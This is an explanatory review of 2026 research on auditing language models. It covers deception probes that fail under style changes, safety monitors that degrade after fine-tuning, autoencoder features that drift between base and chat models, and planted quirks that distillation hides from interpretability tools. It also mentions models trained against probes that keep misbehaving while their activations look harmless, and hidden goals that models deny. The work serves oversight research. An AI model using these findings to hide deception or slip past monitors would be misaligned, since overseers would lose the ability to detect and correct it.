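In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in how the released code set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%. Several 2026 studies tested probes under different conditions.

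Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. Two of the detectors were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to yes/no questions, and one was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. To get lies, the researchers took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added instructions or pressure to answer falsely.

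They then fine-tuned 13 model organisms to lie without being instructed to, and checked the models' beliefs using their written reasoning. One model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information.

Three of the four detectors did badly on these organisms. Cooney and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gets 0.5. The three detectors' median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. The best of the three was a new probe that asks "Did you lie?" after each answer. The fourth detector, which read the organisms' reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen organisms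 whose beliefs were visible there. The results on trained lies are more relevant to an auditor, since a model with a hidden trigger will not have a prompt telling it to lie.

Changes in writing style made deception probes less accurate even when the models were instructed to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. The models then had to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49, no better than guessing, for 27 billion.

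Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the score on the other four to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. The paper attributes the weakness entirely to narrow training data, but for the largest model, most of the recovery seems to have come from reading a different layer in the second experiment. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the other four. An auditor who had picked the original layer because of its near-perfect score would have had no warning of the weakness.

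In the same experiments, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe scored these examples as highly as the real lies, so it may have been detecting an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie. A probe that detects only the instruction would not help find a model that deceives without being told to.

Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of deception. On the 27-billion model, a probe trained on instructed false answers to factual questions scored 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on cases where the model's answer contradicted its own belief. A score of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive.

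Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a milder version of this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. Their probe, trained on role-play, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect the behaviours, but the role-play probe had learned a combination of directions that captured it less well.

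They then asked a language model to describe those directions and rate how likely each was to apply beyond role-play. A probe using only the 19 top-rated directions improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar limit. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the prompt asked for dishonesty, making a false statement the expected one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reports that the biggest difference between the probes was the make-up of their training data.

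The strongest result in favour of probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), they argue that earlier probes had too little data and too simple a design. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In most cases the transcript itself shows that the model had reason to know, for example when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They also built larger probes, the most flexible of which combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

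These probes were tested on the kind of hidden goal that the detectors in the AI Security Institute's study had failed to find. In one comparison, two model organisms both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text showed which one, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The highest AUROC in a comparison of this kind was 0.997.

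This is an advance for auditing because nobody has to find a trigger. The auditor can ask the model about a goal and read its activations when it denies having that goal. But the auditor still has to think of the right goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which goals to ask about because other researchers had trained them into the models. The method also depends on the model knowing that it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even if it were honest. If the probe detected nothing in such a model, that would be little evidence that the goal was absent.

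### Absence as a probability

A claim that a behaviour is absent can be useful without being certain. Cooney and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reports at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Their "strong hope" is that lie detectors will one day support such claims, though they say current methods fall well short. Their "weak hope", which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be one tool among several, useful even if they detect something that is only correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

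Developers already release models on incomplete evidence, and an estimate of the remaining risk would help them decide which ones need further checks or closer monitoring. Writing about interpretability in general, Barez and colleagues say that partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services, though they would ask for more in high-stakes uses.

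Several clean results are stronger evidence than one if the methods fail for different reasons. A search of sparse-autoencoder features could miss a mechanism that a probe would detect, and vice versa. But if both methods were run on the same ordinary prompts, both could miss a behaviour whose trigger was not in those prompts, so the second clean result would add little.

How far a clean result should lower the estimated risk depends on the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and on how likely the behaviour was before testing. That prior likelihood is different for a model that a company trained on its own data than for one downloaded from a stranger. The 2026 tests show how much a detector's performance can change between settings. A developer who had relied on Anthropic's 0.993 for defection probes would have badly overestimated how well they worked in the models that Mahmoud and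 colleagues tested.

A detector's sensitivity, measured on the original chat model, may not hold for the phone model or any other successor. To report a probability that a hidden behaviour is absent from the phone model, the developer would have to plant known behaviours in copies of it and measure how many the detector finds.

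## Safety monitors kept after quantization and fine-tuning

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of its Gemini models. A developer may later quantize a monitored model to save money, or fine-tune it for a customer, but leave the probe unchanged.

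### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B with 7 billion. Each had four monitors, all of them linear probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model answers:

- The harmfulness monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
- The privacy monitor separates text that contains personal information from text that doesn't.
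- The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer program.
- The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes requests from low-stakes ones on the same topics, using artificial examples built from templates.

Duan then changed the models in twelve ways. Five were quantization methods. Three were fine-tuning runs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. One run taught general instruction following, one taught refusal and safety, and one taught the model to rewrite text without personal information. Three more merged those added weights into the original ones, which should give nearly the same model in a different form. The last, QLoRA, applied safety fine-tuning to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

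The study tested each monitor at six layers and trained five versions of each probe on different samples of the training data. A "cell" is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe version. The full grid would have had 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized formats were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

Duan's main measure, ΔAUC, is the frozen probe's AUROC on the updated model minus its AUROC on the original model, using the same test examples. A cell has a "big drop" if the AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" if it ends below 0.70. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.89 is a big drop but not an operational failure. The analysis includes only probes that started at 0.75 or higher, so every operational failure is also a big drop. Duan fixed these criteria before the full run.

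### What quantization and fine-tuning did

Quantization did little damage to the monitors. Of the 840 quantized cells, 1.9% had a big drop and none failed. Fine-tuning did much more. Big drops occurred in 43% of the LoRA cells, 43% of the merged cells and 54% of the QLoRA cells, and 13.75% of each group failed. With any threshold for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate stayed below 7% for quantized models and above 35% for fine-tuned ones.

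Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. The merged and unmerged models failed in almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the developer stores them. QLoRA did the most damage, even though 4-bit rounding did very little by itself. A monitor could therefore pass a check after quantization and fail one after fine-tuning.

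The 2,520 cells amount to far fewer independent tests. Within each group of five, the cells differ only in the sample used to train the probe. The merged models nearly duplicate the unmerged ones, and all the cells come from two base models with four sets of added weights each. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages could be quite different on other models.

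The four monitors also differed a lot from one another.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuned models only | Failures, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | 57% | 82–86% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | 50–54% | 4% |
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 28–31% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

The fourth column is calculated from Duan's counts. A third of each monitor's cells come from quantized models, where big drops were rare, so the overall rates understate the problem for developers who fine-tune. The column gives ranges because the 16 big drops among quantized cells could belong to any of the monitors. By this calculation, fine-tuning badly damaged the privacy monitor more than four times out of five.

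Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy monitor did so badly. First, it detects a narrow feature of the text, which may occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on how to handle personal information, which is what the monitor detects. The monitor also had less room to fall because it started at 0.85.

Safety fine-tuning should have damaged the refusal monitor for the second of those reasons, but it mostly didn't. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it. That may be true, but the refusal monitor classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and does not predict whether the model will refuse. Fine-tuning could change how often a model refuses without changing how it represents the difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

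A small change in AUROC can also accompany a larger loss in detection. For the high-stakes monitor, the median change in AUROC was only −0.014, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the median change in the share of high-stakes requests caught was −12 percentage points.

### The signal moves but survives

A frozen probe could fail because fine-tuning destroyed the information it reads or moved that information to a different direction. In the first section's toy example, the direction (2, 0, −1) gave the honest average, (1, 0, 2), a score of 0 and the deceptive average, (3, 0, 1), a score of 5. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the honest average alone and moves the deceptive one to (1, 2, 1). The averages are as far apart as before, but their scores along the old direction are now 0 and 1. Because individual answers scatter around their averages, the scores of many honest and deceptive answers would overlap,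 and the AUROC would fall. A probe trained on the new model would use the direction (0, 2, −1), which gives the averages scores of −2 and 3 and restores the gap of 5.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to test whether the information the old probes used was gone or had only moved to a different direction. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the information was still there and only its direction had changed.

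Training a new probe requires labelled examples, which may be hard to get for something like deception. Duan's repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that turns each new activation into the corresponding old one. The developer then runs the frozen probe on the translated activations. In the toy example, a map that adds the second number to the first and sets the second to zero would turn (1, 2, 1) back into (3, 0, 1) and leave (1, 0, 2) unchanged. One map per layer works for every monitor at that layer.

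Duan tried this on a separate grid of 216 cells, fitting the map on prompts that were not in the test data. In 105 cells the monitor had not degraded enough to need repair. The map repaired all of the other 111, of which 51 were privacy monitors. The privacy monitors originally scored 0.855 AUROC, had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and scored 0.853 to 0.861 after repair. The repaired harmfulness monitors also matched their original scores. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the monitors much worse, which suggests that the repair works by finding a real correspondence between the two models.

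A monitor counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, so the finding that all 111 were repaired is weaker than it sounds. A monitor that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and came back to 0.71 would pass. The privacy and harmfulness scores show that many repairs were much better than this, but the count alone doesn't distinguish them from marginal repairs.

Duan also reports that no monitor needed its scores recalibrated. That result is not very informative, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, and recalibration normally doesn't change the ranking. Suppose an update raised every score in the toy example by 3. The AUROC would be unchanged, but the average score for honest answers would be 3, above the cut-off of 2.5, and the probe would flag most honest answers. A developer who realigns a monitor therefore still has to check its cut-off on the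 new model.

The map also can't help with anything the old model did not represent. It translates the new model's activations into the old model's, so if fine-tuning has added a new kind of deception, nothing in the procedure would make the old probe detect it.

### How far the result extends

Both of Duan's models are small, and the fine-tuning was light. A new version of a commercial model may go through much more training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of showing it examples. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. The probe read information held in the context, which is not a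 safety property, and it is unclear whether the model lost that information or began to represent it in a way that a linear probe reads poorly. The result is still a reason not to assume that Duan's 98% applies to heavier training.

None of the four monitors detects deception, so the developer in the running example can't get a direct answer for the customer-service model. One smaller result is discouraging for deception probes, which often read the model's response because that is where the lie is. In Duan's comparison across 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for monitors that read the response and by 0.030 for monitors that read the prompt.

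Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which monitors an update would damage, using information available before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy, its layer and the type of update. Its score measures how well the predicted order of damage matched the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. When a family of updates was left out of its training data, the predictor scored 0.72 on that family, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When one of the two models was left out, it scored 0.67 and the table 0.64. A developer could therefore use the predictor to decide which monitors to check first after a new kind of update, but for a new model it adds little to the table. Duan presents it only as a way to set priorities, and recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization.

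The drift in these experiments was a side effect of training for something else. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model directly against a fixed probe moves its activations to the side the probe classifies as harmless, while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Dictionaries that fit but no longer mean the same

Sparse autoencoders take much more compute to train than probes, so developers have a stronger incentive to reuse them. Developers most often reuse them between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model fine-tuned from it.

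In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether an autoencoder trained on a base model still works on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base autoencoder did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It did not work on first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. It also failed on a few tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These were under 1% of all tokens, and the researchers excluded them from most measurements.

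Later tests on other fine-tuned versions also gave mixed results. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, features' activity had an average correlation of 0.96 with their activity in the base model. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code, the average was 0.39. An auditor can get some warning of a poor match by comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations before trying the dictionary, since the activations were very similar in the Mistral pair and much less so in the Gemma pair.

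Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary's directions can still be added up to give the new model's activations, but not that each direction appears in the same situations as before. The first section's example described an activation as 0.9 of a feature that responds to apologies plus 0.4 of one that responds to French text. Suppose that after the customer-service training, the first feature also becomes active whenever a user asks for a refund. The label "apologies" would now be wrong, but the reconstruction score would be the same.

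In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on the base models. On the chat models, these autoencoders left only 7 to 8 percentage points more of the activations' variance unexplained, and most of that increase came from switching to chat text rather than from switching models.

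They then ran both models of each pair on identical text and kept the tokens where the two models' activations differed noticeably, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. The result was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share only about 18 to 67 of them. So the same dictionary described both models fairly well, but it often used different features for each on these tokens.

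To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues found the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by comparing average activations on harmful and benign requests. They then ranked features in the base and chat models separately by how much more active each feature was on harmful requests. Only five features appeared in both top-64 lists, so an audit based on the base model's list could miss most of the chat model's top features.

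They used each list to build an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. When added on benign requests, the chat-feature direction made the model refuse about half of them, and the base-feature direction fewer than 5%. An auditor who identified the "harmful request" features in the base model and then watched or edited them in the chat model would mostly have the wrong features.

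There is some reason to discount the figure of five out of 64. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template, but the base model has no chat format, so they read its activations at a line break. Some of the gap could come from this difference in position. The comparison also covers only one layer of one small model, and it is unsurprising that a base model, which doesn't refuse, treats harmful requests differently. The intervention results are stronger evidence because they show that the two lists have different effects in the same model.

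An auditor can therefore reuse the dictionary more readily than the labels. A team that examined the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour in the old model could keep the autoencoder if it still reconstructs well, but would have to rank the features again in the new model because the top 1,000 may have changed. A claim that "none of the relevant features causes deception" depends on that ranking, so it doesn't carry over with the dictionary.

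### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal mechanisms persist through fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, keeps track of objects. A prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The paper identifies a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object.

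They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, one on user conversations and two on arithmetic. They disabled all the other attention heads and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (original) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B (conversations) | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic, LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
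| FLoat-7B (arithmetic, all weights) | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit recovered 88 to 97% of each fine-tuned model's performance, while random sets of the same number of heads recovered almost nothing. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit did better than the full original Llama. Each group of heads also kept the same function. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, Llama's accuracy rose to the level of the fine-tuned model. This copying would not work if the two models represented objects in incompatible ways.

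This result is good for an auditor who wants to reuse a circuit description, but it has one important gap. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. It was still mostly true after fine-tuning that the original heads performed the task, but they were no longer the only heads that did. An auditor who disabled only the original circuit to remove a dangerous ability could leave about a hundred other heads contributing to it.

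Prakash and colleagues point out that the study covers one task and three fine-tuned models. Llama-7B could already do the task, but safety auditors worry more about fine-tuning that gives a model a new behaviour.

### One misalignment direction or several

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Because different training sets can produce this effect, researchers can test whether differently fine-tuned copies of one model misbehave through the same mechanism.

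In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that mechanistic safety findings do carry over between models that behave alike. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of these similarities were above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also used the direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. If this held generally, an auditor who found the direction once could reuse it on every fine-tuned copy.

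Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that some of the components match too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and ranked 368 attention heads in each model by how far each pushed activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original Qwen reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. The misalignment rates are rough because the final tests used only nine prompts.

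*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar finding about weights. Removing weights linked to one harmful domain before fine-tuning a model on another often reduced the resulting misalignment.

The medical, financial and sports datasets are all harmful, and in all three, people ask for advice. When Li and colleagues tried training sets in other formats, the shared direction largely disappeared. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction had a similarity of −0.04 with one from a model trained on insecure code. For Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad medical advice as computer code, and the directions from the two versions had a similarity of only 0.46.

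They then tested whether removing the insecure-code direction would work as a safeguard for the medical Olmo model. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

One possible explanation is that the insecure-code direction was never a clean measure of misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir warn that a direction found by comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones may also reflect their style and content. Code-format training also tends to produce weaker misalignment, so there may be less of it to measure. The two models might therefore share a mechanism that this method fails to isolate, but that would not help a developer who has only the extracted direction. Although both models came from the same base, an auditor who reused one model's direction on the other without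 testing it would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

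## One planted behaviour, installed by seven training methods and by distillation

The medical-advice and insecure-code models were trained differently and probably also misbehaved to different degrees, so either difference could explain why one model's direction failed on the other. To isolate the effect of training, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless habit in copies of a model by seven training methods, adjusting each until all the copies showed the habit about equally often. They then measured how easily four interpretability tools could find it. The tools' scores varied widely between copies that behaved alike.

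### Three quirks and seven methods

Each habit, or "quirk", has a trigger and a reaction. When the subject is cake, some models repeat eight false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F or need a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Others steer talk about food towards Italian dishes, and the rest bring up submarines whenever the subject is military. The researchers planted each of the three quirks in two base models with about a billion parameters each: OLMo 2, whose training data and pipeline are public, and Google's Gemma 3.

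They used four kinds of training:

- Transcripts: the model trains on chat answers that show the quirk.
- Documents: the model trains on invented news articles, advertisements and résumés that convey the quirk indirectly.
- Preference pairs: each example holds two answers to the same prompt, one with the quirk and one without, and training makes the model favour the answer with the quirk.
- Blended preference pairs: the researchers rerun a stage of OLMo's original training that uses about 378,000 preference pairs, after altering or adding a small share of the pairs (under 2.5%) so that they carry the quirk.

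Six of the seven methods use transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each either with quirk data only or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh, blending, is the most realistic because it imitates a fault that enters with a developer's ordinary data, while the other six add a short round of narrow training to a finished model. For Gemma, the researchers added OLMo's preference stage to the finished model and blended the quirk into that stage.

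Installing each of three quirks in two base models by seven methods gives 42 models. Repeat runs with reshuffled data and a second version of the submarine data bring the total to 61.

### How the researchers made the behaviour "the same"

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, however the model acquired it. The researchers therefore matched the models in four steps.

1. They set aside prompts that should trigger the quirk, such as questions about baking a cake, and kept them out of the training data.
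2. Each model answered each prompt once, and another language model judged whether the answer showed the quirk. The share of answers that did is the quirk expression rate. If 131 of 435 answers repeat a false fact about cakes, the rate is 30%.
3. They adjusted the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) and the number of training examples until the seven versions had similar rates on one set of prompts.
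4. They measured the final rates on a separate set of 435 prompts that had played no part in the tuning.

On the final set, nearly every model came within 6 percentage points of the blended model. OLMo's cake models ended near 30%, except those trained on documents, which ended near 24%. Its Italian-food models ended near 12% and its submarine models between 75% and 81%. Without quirk training, OLMo repeats the cake errors or favours Italian food about 3% of the time, and it mentions submarines in 21% of its answers on military subjects.

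The methods needed very different amounts of training to reach similar rates. The blended submarine model saw about 385,000 examples, roughly 7,000 of which carried the quirk. The model trained on unmixed preference pairs came within 6 points of that model's rate after 368 examples.

The researchers also checked how the models behaved outside the trigger. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1%. They then had a language model that had not been told about the quirks read each model's ordinary output and guess what was odd about it. This exposed the quirk in OLMo's document-trained submarine models, so the researchers left those models and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results. Otherwise the tools could have got credit for finding a quirk that was already visible in ordinary output.

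The match is still approximate. The judge agreed with known labels about 99% of the time for cakes and submarines but only 89% for Italian food. Two models that both repeat a false fact on 30% of the prompts could also be repeating it on different prompts, much as the 100 BERT models scored nearly the same on one test but differed on another. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates do not remove every behavioural difference.

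### Four tools for finding a quirk

In the main experiments, all four tools used model diffing. The reference model was a version from before the quirk training, so subtracting its activations from the quirky model's on the same text left only what training had changed.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. The researchers collected activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk, inserted them into the oracle's activations, and asked it what information they contained. A second language model, the investigator, read 250 of the oracle's descriptions at a time and guessed the quirk. Two judges marked each guess, one checking the general topic and the other the details. The accuracy figures below are the share of verdicts that marked a guess correct, at whichever of two layers worked better. An auditor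 looking for an unknown quirk would not know which layer to use.

For steering, the researchers averaged the differences over 10,000 ordinary exchanges and added a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answered prompts such as "Tell me a story". If the average contains information about submarines, the story may mention them. The researchers used the largest multiple that left the text coherent. An investigator compared the steered and unsteered answers and guessed the quirk, and a grader rated the guess from 1 to 5.

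The logit lens translates activations into words. A transformer ends by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer, or to the difference between two models' activations. The researchers took the 100 most probable tokens, had a judge mark those related to the quirk, and added up their probabilities.

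Early layers represent information in a slightly different form from the one the final matrix takes as input. The Jacobian lens corrects for how representations change from layer to layer, so it works better than the logit lens early in the network. At the last layer, the two are identical.

The investigators using oracles and steering did not know the quirk, but the judge who scored the two lenses did. A high lens score therefore means the clue is present, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for might still miss it.

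### How much the training method mattered

The spread is clear among OLMo's submarine models. The table gives each model's quirk rate and its logit-lens score at the last layer, where they scored highest.

| Training method | Answers on military subjects that show the quirk | Lens probability on quirk-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Blended preference pairs | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
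| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model trained only on transcripts scored 20 times as high as the blended one, although it brought up submarines slightly less often. A stronger quirk therefore cannot explain its higher score.

Activation oracles also did badly on the blended models, getting only 10.8% of verdicts right, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. For oracles and steering, the blended model had the lowest or second-lowest score in nearly every comparison, for each quirk and on both base models. The main exception was the logit lens on the Italian-food models. Apart from the low scores for blending, the training methods had no stable order. A method that made a quirk easy to find in one family could hide one well in another.

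Diluting the quirk data with unrelated data did not consistently hide the quirk. Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier found that even a little unrelated data reliably made quirks harder to find. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in equal amounts, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight OLMo comparisons, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four. Duplicates may have affected this test. They made up about 36% of the dataset that supplied most of the unrelated examples, so the mixed models probably saw some examples repeatedly.

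The original submarine data came from existing conversations, with the preferred answers rewritten to mention submarines. The researchers also had a language model write a new dataset from scratch and trained new models on it to similar quirk rates. These models were generally harder to read than the originals, though the size of the gap varied and the ranking of the training methods changed. The researchers have not identified which features of the data are responsible.

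The results also depended on the base model. For Italian food, the training methods ranked in a similar order on OLMo and Gemma under oracles and steering. For cakes, the rankings differed substantially, and for submarines the comparison was mixed. An auditor who chose a tool because it worked on OLMo would have to test it again on Gemma.

The order of the training examples mattered little. The researchers trained OLMo's cake models with three orderings, and scores varied far less between orderings than between training methods. This suggests that the differences between methods are not just luck. However, the cake quirk was generally hard to find under any method, which leaves less room for scores to vary, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks. All the repeats also started from the same trained weights, so the result does not cover a model retrained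 from random weights.

These differences in score do not prove that the seven methods produce the quirk by different mechanisms. The researchers collected activations on general chat or unrelated prompts, where the trigger is rare or absent, so the tools mostly pick up traces that training left across the model's activations. These traces may have little to do with the computation that puts a submarine into an answer, and they could differ between the seven models even if all seven used the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva's test of whether two models perform a task in the same way would compare the mechanisms more directly, but someone would first have to locate the components involved.

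The traces themselves matter to an auditor, though, because they are what the tools detect. A tool's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another model that shows the same behaviour at the same rate.

### What happened to the distilled students

Developers routinely build successor models the way the 96 students were built. Each student was a clean model trained on the answers that a teacher with a quirk gave to prompts about the quirk's subject. The researchers paired Gemma students with OLMo teachers and vice versa, because a student that shares its teacher's starting weights can pick up traits from unrelated data. Half of the students were also trained on their teacher's answers to ordinary prompts.

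The researchers tuned each student's training until its quirk rate matched its teacher's. They then compared the students with models of the same design that had learned the quirk directly. After exclusions, 75 students of trained teachers remained.

| Group | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, blended preference pairs | 10.8% |
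| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers, including blended | 5.6% |

Students had lower accuracy in every quirk family and on both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The researchers also ran steering and the two lenses on a selection of students and found similar trends. Students of teachers trained on ordinary preference pairs scored 6.0%, lower than the blended models themselves, and students of blended teachers scored 4.8%.

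The phone model in the running example is in this position, apart from its scale. If the original chat model had a hidden quirk that an oracle could describe, the phone model could show the quirk just as often while the oracle usually missed it.

### Why the students are harder to read

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the cause may be style. Data written to install a quirk look unlike the model's own answers, and fine-tuning on such data may leave traces of the unusual style, which the tools pick up. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, which show the quirk in the teacher's usual style, so it would learn the quirk without those traces.

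The differences between students fit this idea if some teachers pass on more style than others. A teacher trained on transcripts learns to imitate them, so its answers may keep some of their style. The two answers in a preference pair are meant to differ mainly in the quirk, so a teacher trained on such pairs has less style to learn and pass on. This would explain why students of preference-trained teachers were the hardest to read.

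The students of prompted teachers fit the pattern less well. The researchers made these teachers without any training, by instructing a clean model in its prompt to show the quirk. Their students stayed relatively easy to read, which shows that distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. However, other differences make the comparison harder to interpret. Prompted teachers showed the quirk on as many as 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and some of their students revealed it in ordinary output. A clean model following an awkward instruction may also write unnaturally.

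Dilution is another possible cause, because the researchers kept all of a teacher's answers, with or without the quirk. An Italian-food student saw the quirk in only about one answer in eight, while the quirk appears in nearly every answer in transcripts written to install it. But dilution can't explain why students of transcript-trained teachers scored about five times as high as students of preference-trained ones, because the two groups of teachers had similar quirk rates.

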